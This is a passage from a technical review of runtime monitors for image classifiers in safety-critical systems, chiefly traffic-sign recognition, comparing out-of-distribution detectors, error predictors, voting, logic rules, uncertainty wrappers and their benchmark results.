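The model scope is also open to the objection that it includes images the network gets right by luck. A network may correctly label a snow-covered sign "stop" merely because a patch of red is visible. The model scope includes this image, so an alarm would count as false, although nobody had good reason to trust the decision. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, take a similar position. They accept that an unfamiliar situation need not be unsafe and that a system may handle it well. But the argument that a system is safe assumes certain operating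 conditions and gives no guarantee outside them.

The weight of this objection depends on the evidence. A random guess among 43 kinds of sign is right about 2% of the time, so if a classifier read 80% of snow-covered signs correctly in a proper test, luck would not explain the result. The engineers could then treat snow as a tested condition. For a single strange image without such a test, the warning seems justified even if the classifier's answer turns out to be correct.

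Hodge and colleagues also criticise some researchers for the opposite mistake of treating an OOD detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of how safely the system will operate. This equates "in distribution" with "safe".

A monitor can try to detect both misclassified inputs and out-of-distribution inputs. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves, for several ways of stating the problem, that the best rule for rejecting decisions has to balance these two goals. Li, Sha and colleagues put this into practice with two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for confidence, and accept a decision only if both pass their thresholds.

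The error measure here is the share of accepted decisions that were wrong or concerned an out-of-distribution (OOD) picture, averaged over all levels of strictness. On CIFAR-100, with OOD pictures very different from the training data, adding the best second score to confidence reduced this share from 36.8% to 31.3%. With OOD pictures similar to the training data, the share fell only from 20.2% to 19.6%. These figures are optimistic because the best pair of thresholds was chosen after the results were known. New kinds of traffic sign are probably closer to the case with similar pictures.

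### When the network discards the difference

Other critics accept the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs but doubt that a classifier's inner layers contain enough information to do it. Two different images can produce the same activity in a layer, which *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls feature collapse. A monitor that reads only that layer cannot tell the two images apart.

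*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, they almost entirely overlapped with the cats in the monitored layer. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so nothing pushed it to learn the difference. Similarly, GTSRB has no class for a speed limit of 40, and a classifier trained on it could in principle treat a 40 sign much like one of the limits in its training data.

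To estimate how well any monitor could do, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's inner values for both familiar images and OOD images, which a real monitor would not have for training. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult set of new classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier or a different layer might separate more of the images. Still, the result suggests that better distance measures alone will not solve the problem.

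They also describe a conflict with good engineering. A sign classifier should give the same answer in fog as in sunshine, so its designers try to make it insensitive to fog. The better they succeed, the less trace of the fog may remain for a monitor to detect. Improving detection can also make the classifier less accurate. In one experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about OOD pictures. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by over 10%. For a car, it is usually more important to read the sign correctly than to detect the fog.

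Whether a monitor detects an unfamiliar object can also depend on how closely the object resembles the part of the image the classifier uses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a skin-lesion classifier on images marked with ink. The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles the lesions, with an AUROC 31.5% higher than for black ink. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 methods they tested did worse when the foreign object looked unlike the part of the image the classifier uses. The study measured how well the methods detect ink and other artefacts, not wrong diagnoses. Missing black ink may do no harm if the ink doesn't affect the classifier's output.

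### ODD, OOD and OMS monitors

If a monitor reads an inner layer and finds something unusual, the cause may be an unusual image or the network's misreading of an ordinary one. The monitor cannot tell which. For this reason, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues propose a stricter division of monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), according to what they observe:

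| Type | What it observes | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Position, weather and similar data, often from other sensors | Conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), for which the system was not designed |
| OOD monitor | The image itself, before the network processes it | Images unlike the training data |
| OMS monitor | The network's inner layers or outputs | Signs that the network is making a mistake |

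An ODD monitor usually checks explicit rules, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance, which makes it easier to certify. An OOD monitor might compare an image's brightness and saturation with the ranges in the training data. A monitor is an OMS monitor if it reads the network's internal activity, uses the network's confidence, or checks whether successive outputs are consistent. Methods based on on/off patterns, boxes, Mahalanobis distances and nearest neighbours therefore belong in the third row, although their inventors presented many of them as OOD detectors.

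Dario and colleagues conclude that researchers should always score monitors that check a classifier against its training data by whether the classifier's decisions are correct. Cheng and colleagues did this in 2018 by counting misclassifications among the images their monitor flagged. But scoring a monitor this way does not change what it can detect.

Researchers disagree about which inputs and errors count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues classify adversarial attacks as OOD, while Dario and colleagues count them as a source of in-distribution errors. Hodge and colleagues illustrate their scheme with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. A third sign may be missing from what the network learned because of how the engineers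 set up the training. Hodge and colleagues call the last two OOD with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues would count a failure as an in-distribution error if the training data cover the sign.

The boundaries are just as hard to respect in practice. Dario and colleagues assume for simplicity that all training data lie within the operational design domain (ODD). But when they checked a public collection of runway images against their own definition, only 64% of the training images met it, and they had to remove the rest before training. In their later runway-detection experiment, the three types of monitor caught partly different errors.

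## How do the monitors fare in comparative tests?

Researchers who propose a monitor usually compare it with one or two others, on disturbances they chose themselves. Monitors do worse in broader comparisons. In 2021, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on 79 sets of images built from GTSRB, Belgian traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The sets contained new classes, noise, anomalies, shifts such as fog and snow, and adversarial attacks. The researchers concluded that the monitors were "no more accurate than a random monitor".

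The three monitors were the box monitor, ODIN, and a reconstruction-based monitor. ODIN rescales the network's outputs before computing the softmax confidence and flags inputs with low confidence. The reconstruction-based monitor uses a separate network to reconstruct the input image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar image.

### The 2021 benchmark on traffic signs

Ferreira and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four cells of a monitor's results into one number:

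MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of justified alarms, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of missed errors and TN the number of justified acceptances. A perfect monitor has an MCC of 1, one that is always wrong has −1, and one that raises alarms at random has about 0. The monitor from the introductory example, with 12 justified alarms, 49 false alarms, 8 missed errors and 931 justified acceptances, has an MCC of 0.32. If the classifier were 99.9% accurate and the monitor's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, the MCC would drop to 0.08. MCC values are therefore hard to compare between test sets with different shares of errors. The sign is easier to interpret, because the MCC is positive exactly when the recall is higher than the false alarm rate.

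On familiar GTSRB images, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. Adding a monitor lowered the score to between 0.50 and 0.64. The classifier made few errors on these images, so there was little for a monitor to catch, but it could wrongly reject many correct decisions.

When Belgian signs served as new classes, the box monitor had an MCC of 0.23 and a false alarm rate of 61%. Such a monitor is unusable in a car, but it did better than chance, since a positive MCC means that it flagged more than 61% of the new signs. If half of the images were new signs, the two figures imply that it flagged about 82% of them.

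The results also varied with the disturbance. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on heavy snow and −0.28 on heavy fog. In the fog, it flagged images it should have accepted at a higher rate than images it should have flagged.

### Were the monitors really no better than chance?

A random monitor would score close to 0 on every large test set, so neither 0.81 nor −0.28 looks like chance. Strong and weak results can average out to near zero, and the comparison with a random monitor may mean no more than this. But a monitor that works in snow and fails in fog is hardly more useful to an engineer than a random one, unless the engineer knows beforehand which weather will make it fail. For familiar data, Ferreira and colleagues state their conclusion more mildly in the body of the paper than in the abstract.

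The setup also limits what the benchmark shows about the methods in general. The classifier was LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, and a monitor can only use distinctions that the network has learned. The box monitor used only two dimensions, whereas Henzinger and colleagues store a range for every monitored neuron. Two images that differ clearly across 84 neurons may end up at nearly the same point in two dimensions.

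The third detail is ODIN's threshold of 0.0237. The largest of 43 softmax shares can never be below 1/43, or 0.0233, so the monitor seems to accept almost everything. However, ODIN divides the outputs by a large constant, typically 1,000, which pushes all the shares towards 1/43. The largest share is then about

(1/43) × exp(L / 1,000),

where L is the gap between the largest output and the average output. With this constant, a threshold of 0.0237 requires a gap of about 19, which a trained network can well produce. The threshold is therefore not absurd in itself, but it is delicate. Changing it by only 0.0001 shifts the required gap by about 4.

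Given these weaknesses, the results do not establish that box monitors or ODIN fail on traffic signs in general. However, the weaknesses do not account for the large differences between disturbances, which later comparisons also found with other networks and monitors.

### Traffic-sign comparisons from 2025

Kirchheim and Ortmeier used a much larger network on GTSRB, a WideResNet-40, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Seven of the eight standard detectors they compared reached an AUROC between 96.9% and 99.8%, and the eighth reached 84.1%. These scores are far above chance, but the unfamiliar images included no foreign signs, so the experiment doesn't show how the same detectors would do on the Belgian signs from 2021.

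The near-perfect scores did not carry over to another task either. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the comparison with networks that recognise attributes of faces. The score for softmax confidence fell from 99.0% on traffic signs to 48.7% on faces, slightly worse than guessing, while the score for the Mahalanobis distance fell only from 99.2% to 95.1%. The traffic-sign results alone would have given an engineer little reason to prefer one method to the other.

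Deliberate attacks cause a different kind of failure. *HALO* (2025) compares five methods on GTSRB, using pictures of textures as the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, their AUROC ranged from 91.5% to 99.75%. When the attack altered the familiar signs, one method's AUROC fell to 4.75%, so the altered signs nearly always received higher alarm scores than the textures. On the road, an attacker could use this to cause false alarms.

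HALO is a training method that makes both the classifier and its detection of unfamiliar images harder to attack. Its main experiment used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and textures as the unfamiliar data. An attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255 reduced HALO's AUROC from 96.1% to 85.4%. The AUROC of a simpler method, which trains the network with additional unfamiliar pictures, dropped from 96.6% to 2.5%. But HALO requires engineers to retrain the classifier, while most of the monitors discussed so far leave it unchanged.

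Neither GTSRB comparison counts how many misread signs a method would flag.

### Nineteen monitors on handwritten digits

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that builds, tunes and compares monitors. The program includes 19 monitors and nine datasets, including GTSRB, but the published comparison of all 19 monitors uses a network for MNIST digits. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for three of the monitors. GradNorm is a score based on the size of the network's gradients. The Mahalanobis distance appears twice because its results depended on whether the program ran on a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU).

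| Images to detect | GradNorm | Mahalanobis (GPU) | Mahalanobis (CPU) | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 89 | 62 | 55 | 61 |
| Blurred digits | 88 | 28 | 54 | 60 |
| Rotated digits | 79 | 69 | 52 | 62 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 20 | 64 | 46 | 46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 12 | 56 |
| Japanese characters | 84 | 98 | 53 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0 | 100 | 46 | 78 |

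No monitor was best on every kind of input. GradNorm did better than the other 18 on noise but had the lowest possible score on inverted images. The test counts every altered digit as a case to detect, even if the network still reads it correctly, so a low score on slightly rotated digits may do little harm, but a score of 0 on photographs is a more serious failure.

Some of the differences in the full comparison are probably artefacts. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, softmax confidence scored 78 and the entropy of the network's outputs scored 22, while the energy score reached 75 and the largest raw output 25. The two measures in each pair use closely related information, and their scores add up to 100. It looks as if the program used one measure of each pair in the wrong direction, so that familiar images received the higher alarm scores. Reversing the direction would not fix GradNorm, because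 its score would rise from 0 to 100 on the photographs but fall from 89 to 11 on noise.

The difference between processors is more worrying for a car, because engineers rarely develop the monitor on the car's own computer. Azeem and colleagues found that neuron values differed by at most about a millionth between the two processors. A standard function for estimating the covariance matrix greatly amplified these differences, and the AUROC on inverted images fell from 100 to 12. Engineers should therefore repeat the evaluation on the vehicle's hardware, even if the network and data haven't changed.

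Even on large modern datasets, the monitors' ranking depends on the test images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Mahalanobis distance detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 86.3%, compared with 69.3% for softmax confidence. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes that resemble the known ones, as new traffic signs do, the Mahalanobis distance reached only 39.2%, compared with 56.7% for softmax confidence.

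### Tuning for known disturbances

Engineers often have to set several parameters of a monitor besides its threshold. Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on digits to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The Gaussian monitor then flagged 99% of the photographs and all inverted digits. It also flagged 28.9% of the ordinary digits, but only 28.6% of the noisy ones and about 20% of the blurred ones, so its alarms were not useful for detecting noise or blur.

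The box monitor had the opposite problem. It flagged 9% of ordinary digits and none of the photographs, although the tuning was meant to make it catch them. The tuning program tried parameters at random, so a longer search might have found better ones.

Which of two monitors performs better can depend on what they are tuned for. When Azeem and colleagues tuned for photographs, the Gaussian monitor flagged more noisy digits than the energy score did. When they tuned for Japanese characters, the energy score did better on noise, blur and rotation. The order reversed partly because tuning also changed how many ordinary digits each monitor rejected.

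A good result on the disturbance used for tuning is thus weak evidence of how a monitor handles others. If engineers tune a traffic-sign monitor on rain, fog and blur, testing it on new images with the same disturbances does not show how it handles snow or a cracked lens. To estimate how it handles unfamiliar disturbances, they would have to leave out one disturbance at a time, tune on the rest and test on the one left out. This still covers only the disturbances they thought to include. The worst of these results is more informative than the average, which can hide a failure like the reconstruction monitor's in fog.

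### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The MCC and the AUROC treat all errors as equally bad. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can take the consequences into account. For each image x, they assign a safety score S(x), which is high if the system's subsequent behaviour is safe, and a mission score M(x), which is high if the system makes progress with its task. They compare these scores for the network alone (f), the network with its monitor (f, m) and a perfect network (f*):

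- Safety gain: SG = average of S₍f,m₎(x) − S_f(x)
- Residual hazard: RH = average of S_f*(x) − S₍f,m₎(x)
- Availability cost: AC = average of M_f(x) − M₍f,m₎(x)

The safety gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains. In the simplest case, each missed error reduces safety by one unit, and each false alarm reduces availability by one unit. For n images with TP detected errors, FN missed errors and FP false alarms, SG = TP/n, RH = FN/n and the availability cost (AC) is FP/n. Recall is then SG/(SG + RH), and the false alarm rate is AC/(1 − SG − RH).

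Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 traffic signs and gets 20 wrong. Five of these errors are dangerous, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit, and cost 1 unit each. The other 15 are mild, such as a 30 limit read as a 20, and cost 0.2 units each. The hazard without a monitor is (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.2)/1,000 = 0.008. Two invented monitors each raise 49 false alarms, so both have an availability cost of 0.049:

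| | Dangerous errors caught | Mild errors caught | Recall | SG | RH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1 | 11 | 60% | 0.0032 | 0.0048 |
| Monitor B | 5 | 1 | 30% | 0.0052 | 0.0028 |

Monitor B catches half as many errors but removes more of the hazard. This result depends on how severe each error is judged to be, which has to come from a safety analysis of the whole car.

A monitor can have a positive safety gain without being able to recognise errors. One that flags a random share q of all images has a safety gain of q × e, where e is the classifier's error rate. In an experiment by Guerin and colleagues on brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images, a simple monitor that used the classifier's inner values had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it flagged 23% of the wrong decisions and 23% of the right ones,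 as a random monitor would.

### Counting accidents instead of errors

Guerin and colleagues also simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while the camera image had faults such as smoke, sun glare or missing rows. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detected objects moved consistently from frame to frame. An alarm stopped the car immediately and kept it stopped for the rest of the simulation.

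They scored the same 53 simulations in two ways:

| What counts as a hazard | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detection error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| A collision with the pedestrian | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor had a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 9%, but it prevented only half of the accidents, apparently four out of eight, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Each simulation had 220 frames, so even a low false alarm rate soon led to an alarm, and a single alarm ended the drive. A system that slowed the car instead of stopping it would lose less time, so the 80% loss reflects the choice to stop the car as much as the monitor itself.

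A monitor's safety gain can even be negative. In a third experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor that wrongly rejected a safe site could leave it with only dangerous ones. In that situation, false alarms reduce safety as well as availability.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

The most recent of these comparisons, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft landing. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a normal approach. The OOD monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training data. The OMS monitor uses boxes around the values recorded for correct detections in the network's last layer before the output.

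The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures:

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Wrong results flagged | Right results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | – |
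| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical systems. The error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone reduced it to 18.1% and rejected 11% of all images, compared with 41% for the three together.

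The monitors' combined safety gain of 0.097 is close to the sum of their individual gains, which Dario and colleagues see as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because three monitors with the same individual recalls that flagged errors independently would have a slightly higher combined gain of 0.102. The gains from random alarms would add up in the same way, and the ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than random on these images. The comparison is not entirely fair to the ODD monitor, however, which is meant to reject unsuitable approaches even if the network finds the runway.

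In a second test, they altered the same images with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Some of the results were:

| Disturbance | Hazard without a monitor | OOD: SG | OOD: AC | OMS: SG | OMS: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Very strong brightness | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
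| Light random noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Heavy random noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor caught every error under noise because it rejected nearly every image. With heavy noise this is reasonable, since the network was wrong on 82% of the images. With light noise the network was still right on 68%, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept this high rejection rate because they consider such disturbances rare. Camera defects may be rare, but fog can last for hours.

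The OMS monitor, which had been the most selective on ordinary images, failed under heavy noise. It flagged 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the right ones, giving an MCC of about −0.46. This is probably because it checks the values for each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when noise prevents the network from detecting any.

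## Which other checks can catch errors that resemble the training data?

If a classifier reads a clean 30 sign as an 80, a similarity monitor may accept the decision. To catch such an in-distribution error, a check must use other information, such as how close the decision was, the sign's colour, or how the network classified the same sign a moment earlier. Most of these checks still share weaknesses with the classifier because they depend on the same camera image or training data.

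### Softmax confidence and learned error predictors

The check that needs the least computation flags every decision whose softmax confidence is below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it as a baseline and warned that the confidence is misleading by itself. The check can still work if wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than right ones. It adds no new information, but it uses some that an on/off monitor discards. In the earlier example of a blurred sign with outputs of 2 and 1.9, the activation pattern matched a recorded one exactly, yet the softmax confidence would be only 52%. The check misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

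More elaborate methods have had trouble beating softmax confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared it with learned error predictors, methods from OOD detection, and dropout, which runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. The tests covered familiar images, altered images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence did best overall, as measured by the error rate among accepted decisions, averaged over all thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues prefer this measure to the AUROC because some methods change the classifier itself, and a method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC if the additional errors are easy to detect.

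*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced method consistently beat softmax confidence, and that methods known for better OOD detection were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar images. Neither comparison included traffic signs. Apparently nobody has compared how many misread GTSRB signs these checks and the similarity monitors catch at the same false alarm rate.

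Tests on traffic signs provide some evidence for learned error predictors. In *Increasing Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks via Accuracy Monitoring*, Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) trained a small second network to predict from all 43 softmax shares whether the classifier is right. It can therefore use more than the largest share, such as which other classes came close. They measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The second network scored 0.66 on ordinary German signs, compared with 0.61 for softmax confidence, and 0.70 on rotated and shifted signs, compared with 0.60. The two scored equally on a set that was half adversarial images. However, the second network had an advantage because it also learned from labels for 1% of each test set.

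### Voting among several networks

A second classifier may get a sign right that the first one misreads. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* describes a test of three networks with different designs, all trained on GTSRB. The evaluation used half of the official test set, or 6,315 images:

| Decision by | Accuracy | Severe errors | Mild errors |
|---|---|---|---|
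| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Weighted average of the softmax shares | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote was less accurate than the best single network. The weighted average, which gives safer networks more influence, avoided six of the 17 severe errors, but all six may involve the same physical sign.

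Voting helps so little because the networks tend to fail on the same images. The majority vote can be wrong only if at least two networks are wrong. If their errors were independent, that would happen on 0.31% of the images, or about 19. The vote was wrong on 2.12%, or about 134 images, which is about seven times as many.

The same arithmetic applies to any two checks:

P(both miss an error) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first does).

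Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and each of two monitors misses 40 of them. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 16 of the errors (40% of 40), and together they catch 84. If the second monitor misses 70% of the errors that the first one misses, they catch only 72. If both miss the same 40, they catch 60, no more than either does alone. Even then, the second monitor may raise false alarms on different images, so if each monitor flags 5% of the correct decisions, the pair can flag up to 10%.

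Engineers should therefore measure how often two checks fail together, since this cannot be calculated from each check's recall alone. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao, 2026) proposes such measures for systems that combine several object detectors, and uses them in a driving simulator to choose detectors with complementary errors.

### Rules about colour and shape

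A stop sign is red and has eight sides. Kirchheim and Ortmeier turn such facts into a check. They train one network to recognise the class of a sign, a second to recognise its colour and a third to recognise its shape. This requires no extra labelling, because the class of a training image determines the other two. For each of the 43 classes there is a rule, such as:

If the class is "stop", then the colour is red and the shape is an octagon.

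A Markov logic network gives each rule i a weight wᵢ, which it learns from the training data. Unlike strict logic, it treats a broken rule as evidence of a problem and does not reject the image outright. The alarm score is

D(x) = −(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₄₃φ₄₃(x)),

where φᵢ(x) is 1 if the image satisfies rule i and 0 if it breaks it. In one example, the class network reported a stop sign but the shape network did not report an octagon. The stop-sign rule has a weight of about 4.89, so the alarm score rose by that amount, and an engineer can trace the alarm to this rule.

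The rules can also be combined with another detector. Kirchheim and Ortmeier calculate the share of familiar images that this detector would rate at least as unusual as the new image, then multiply the rule score by that share. Either a broken rule or an unusual image then makes an alarm more likely.

They tested the method on noise and unrelated photographs, not on misread signs. The last column shows how many familiar images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

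| Detector | AUROC | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.23% | 1.85% |
| Ensemble of networks | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Markov logic alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Markov logic + Mahalanobis distance | 99.71% | 1.20% |
| Markov logic + ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |
| Strict logic + ensemble | 99.85% | 0.48% |

The rules alone do much worse than the other detectors because their score is almost a yes or no. Each image has one predicted class, so it can break only the rule for that class. An unfamiliar image that satisfies the rule gets the same score as an ordinary sign, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images also flags nearly all the familiar ones. Adding the rules to the other detectors does improve them, but on GTSRB, strict logic works about as well as Markov logic.

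Rules about colour and shape cannot catch the most common kind of misreading, such as confusing a 30 sign with an 80 sign, because both signs are round with a red rim. The rules can catch a stop sign that the classifier reads as a speed limit, provided the colour or shape network gets it right. A rule about the digits would need another network to read them from the same small or blurred image.

The networks also have to be separate. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let all three share everything except their final layer, which saves memory and computing time, the AUROC of the Markov logic fell from 86% to 54%, hardly better than guessing. With shared layers, adding the rules to the ensemble made it slightly worse. The researchers had expected a decline because shared layers lead to shared errors. If the class output wrongly changes to "stop", the shape output is likely to change to "octagon"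 too.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The checks so far examine the sign. An uncertainty wrapper, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, also considers the conditions in which the camera sees it. The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box and estimates the probability that its decision is wrong:

1. Engineers describe labelled images by quality factors such as rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the lens and motion blur.
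2. An algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of simple questions about these factors, that sorts the images into groups with similar error rates.
3. On separate labelled images, engineers count the errors in each group and calculate an upper limit for its error rate at a chosen level of confidence.
4. While the car drives, the wrapper finds the group for the current conditions and reports its limit.

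*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an uncertainty estimate "dependable" if it is a justified upper limit on the error rate. Low limits require a lot of data. At 99.9% confidence, 200 independent images without an error justify a limit of 3.4%, and a limit of 0.72% requires about 960 such images.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty wrappers on GTSRB in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They added nine kinds of disturbance to the 1,307 image series in the training archive, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. They tested on ten successive images from each series, and the classifier misread 7.89% of these images.

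The estimates were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct decision). An estimator that always gave the overall error rate would score 0.0726. The basic wrapper scored 0.0661, only 9% better. Weather and dirt evidently explain little about which decisions are wrong. The basic wrapper gives the same estimate for decisions about two signs in the same fog, even if one decision is right and the other wrong.

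The stated confidence of 99.9% is also optimistic, because the limits come from about 110,000 images of only 392 physical signs, each shown in ten frames under 28 artificial settings.

### Agreement across successive frames

Groß and colleagues also combined the classifier's decisions on successive frames of a sign by vote, with the latest decision breaking ties. This reduced the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. Part of the improvement in later frames comes from the sign appearing larger, which also makes single decisions more accurate.

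Disagreement between frames is a useful warning too. The extended wrapper uses four factors: the share of decisions that agree with the vote, the number of frames, the number of different answers, and the total certainty of the agreeing decisions. With voting, always giving the overall error rate would score 0.0526, while the extended wrapper scored 0.0356, an improvement of 32%. It could give its lowest limit, an error probability of 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. The share of agreeing decisions and their total certainty were enough to achieve the best score.

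Agreement between successive frames catches errors caused by a brief reflection or a single blurred image, but not errors with a lasting cause. If a branch covers half of a sign in three successive frames, the classifier may make the same mistake in all three. If each of the three matching decisions has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1%, but the true figure may be close to 10%. When Groß and colleagues tried multiplication, the estimated error probabilities were far too low.

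The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* also combines frames. It locks a label once the label has appeared in at least three of the last five readings with high average confidence. A different label can replace it only after at least three readings with clearly higher confidence. On video of dense city traffic at night, this raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%.

Two simplified versions of the system show that consistent labels need not be correct. One locked the first confident label without counting votes, and the other counted votes but never locked a label:

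| Version | Same label in consecutive frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locking without votes | 98.76% | 62.64% |
| Votes without locking | 97.77% | 65.17% |

The first version was more consistent but less accurate, because it also locked in temporary mistakes. A monitor that checked only consistency would have rated it higher.

Voting also takes time. At 71 km/h, the system analysed a new image about every 4 metres. This rate was enough for signs that stayed visible for two or three seconds. Signs that are visible more briefly, such as those at motorway exits, can pass out of view before the system has enough readings.

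### Agreement with a digital map

A digital map that stores speed limits could catch a confusion between 30 and 80 even if the classifier gave the same wrong answer on every frame, because the map's errors have different causes from the camera's. The map can be out of date, or the system may place the car on a parallel road, but neither error depends on how blurred the sign looks.

A disagreement between the classifier and the map does not show which is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier misreads 1% of speed limits and the map is independently wrong about 5%. Among 10,000 signs, the classifier makes 100 errors, and the map disagrees with nearly all of them. But the map is also wrong about 495 signs that the classifier reads correctly, so about five in six disagreements are false alarms. Temporary limits at roadworks are a particular problem because the sign is often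 newer than the map.

There appears to be no published test of this check on traffic-sign classifiers, and GTSRB is unsuitable for one because its images have no location data. The uncertainty wrapper can use location more simply, to check whether the car's GPS position is inside the region the classifier was built for, such as Germany. That would show that a German classifier is being used abroad, but not that it has misread a German sign.

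### Checks on groups of images

Some faults are too small to notice in one image but can be detected by averaging over many. Suppose a neuron's value normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a thin film of dirt on the lens raises its mean by 0.3. For a single image, this shift is well within the normal variation. But the neuron's mean over 100 independent images has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the same shift is three standard deviations.

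SafeML is a family of checks that compare a group of recent images with the training images. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. If the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new ones are 3, 4, 5 and 6, then half of the training values and none of the new ones are 2 or lower. This gap of 0.5 is the largest, so the distance is 0.5. Because SafeML checks similarity, it may miss a group of errors on images that resemble the training images.

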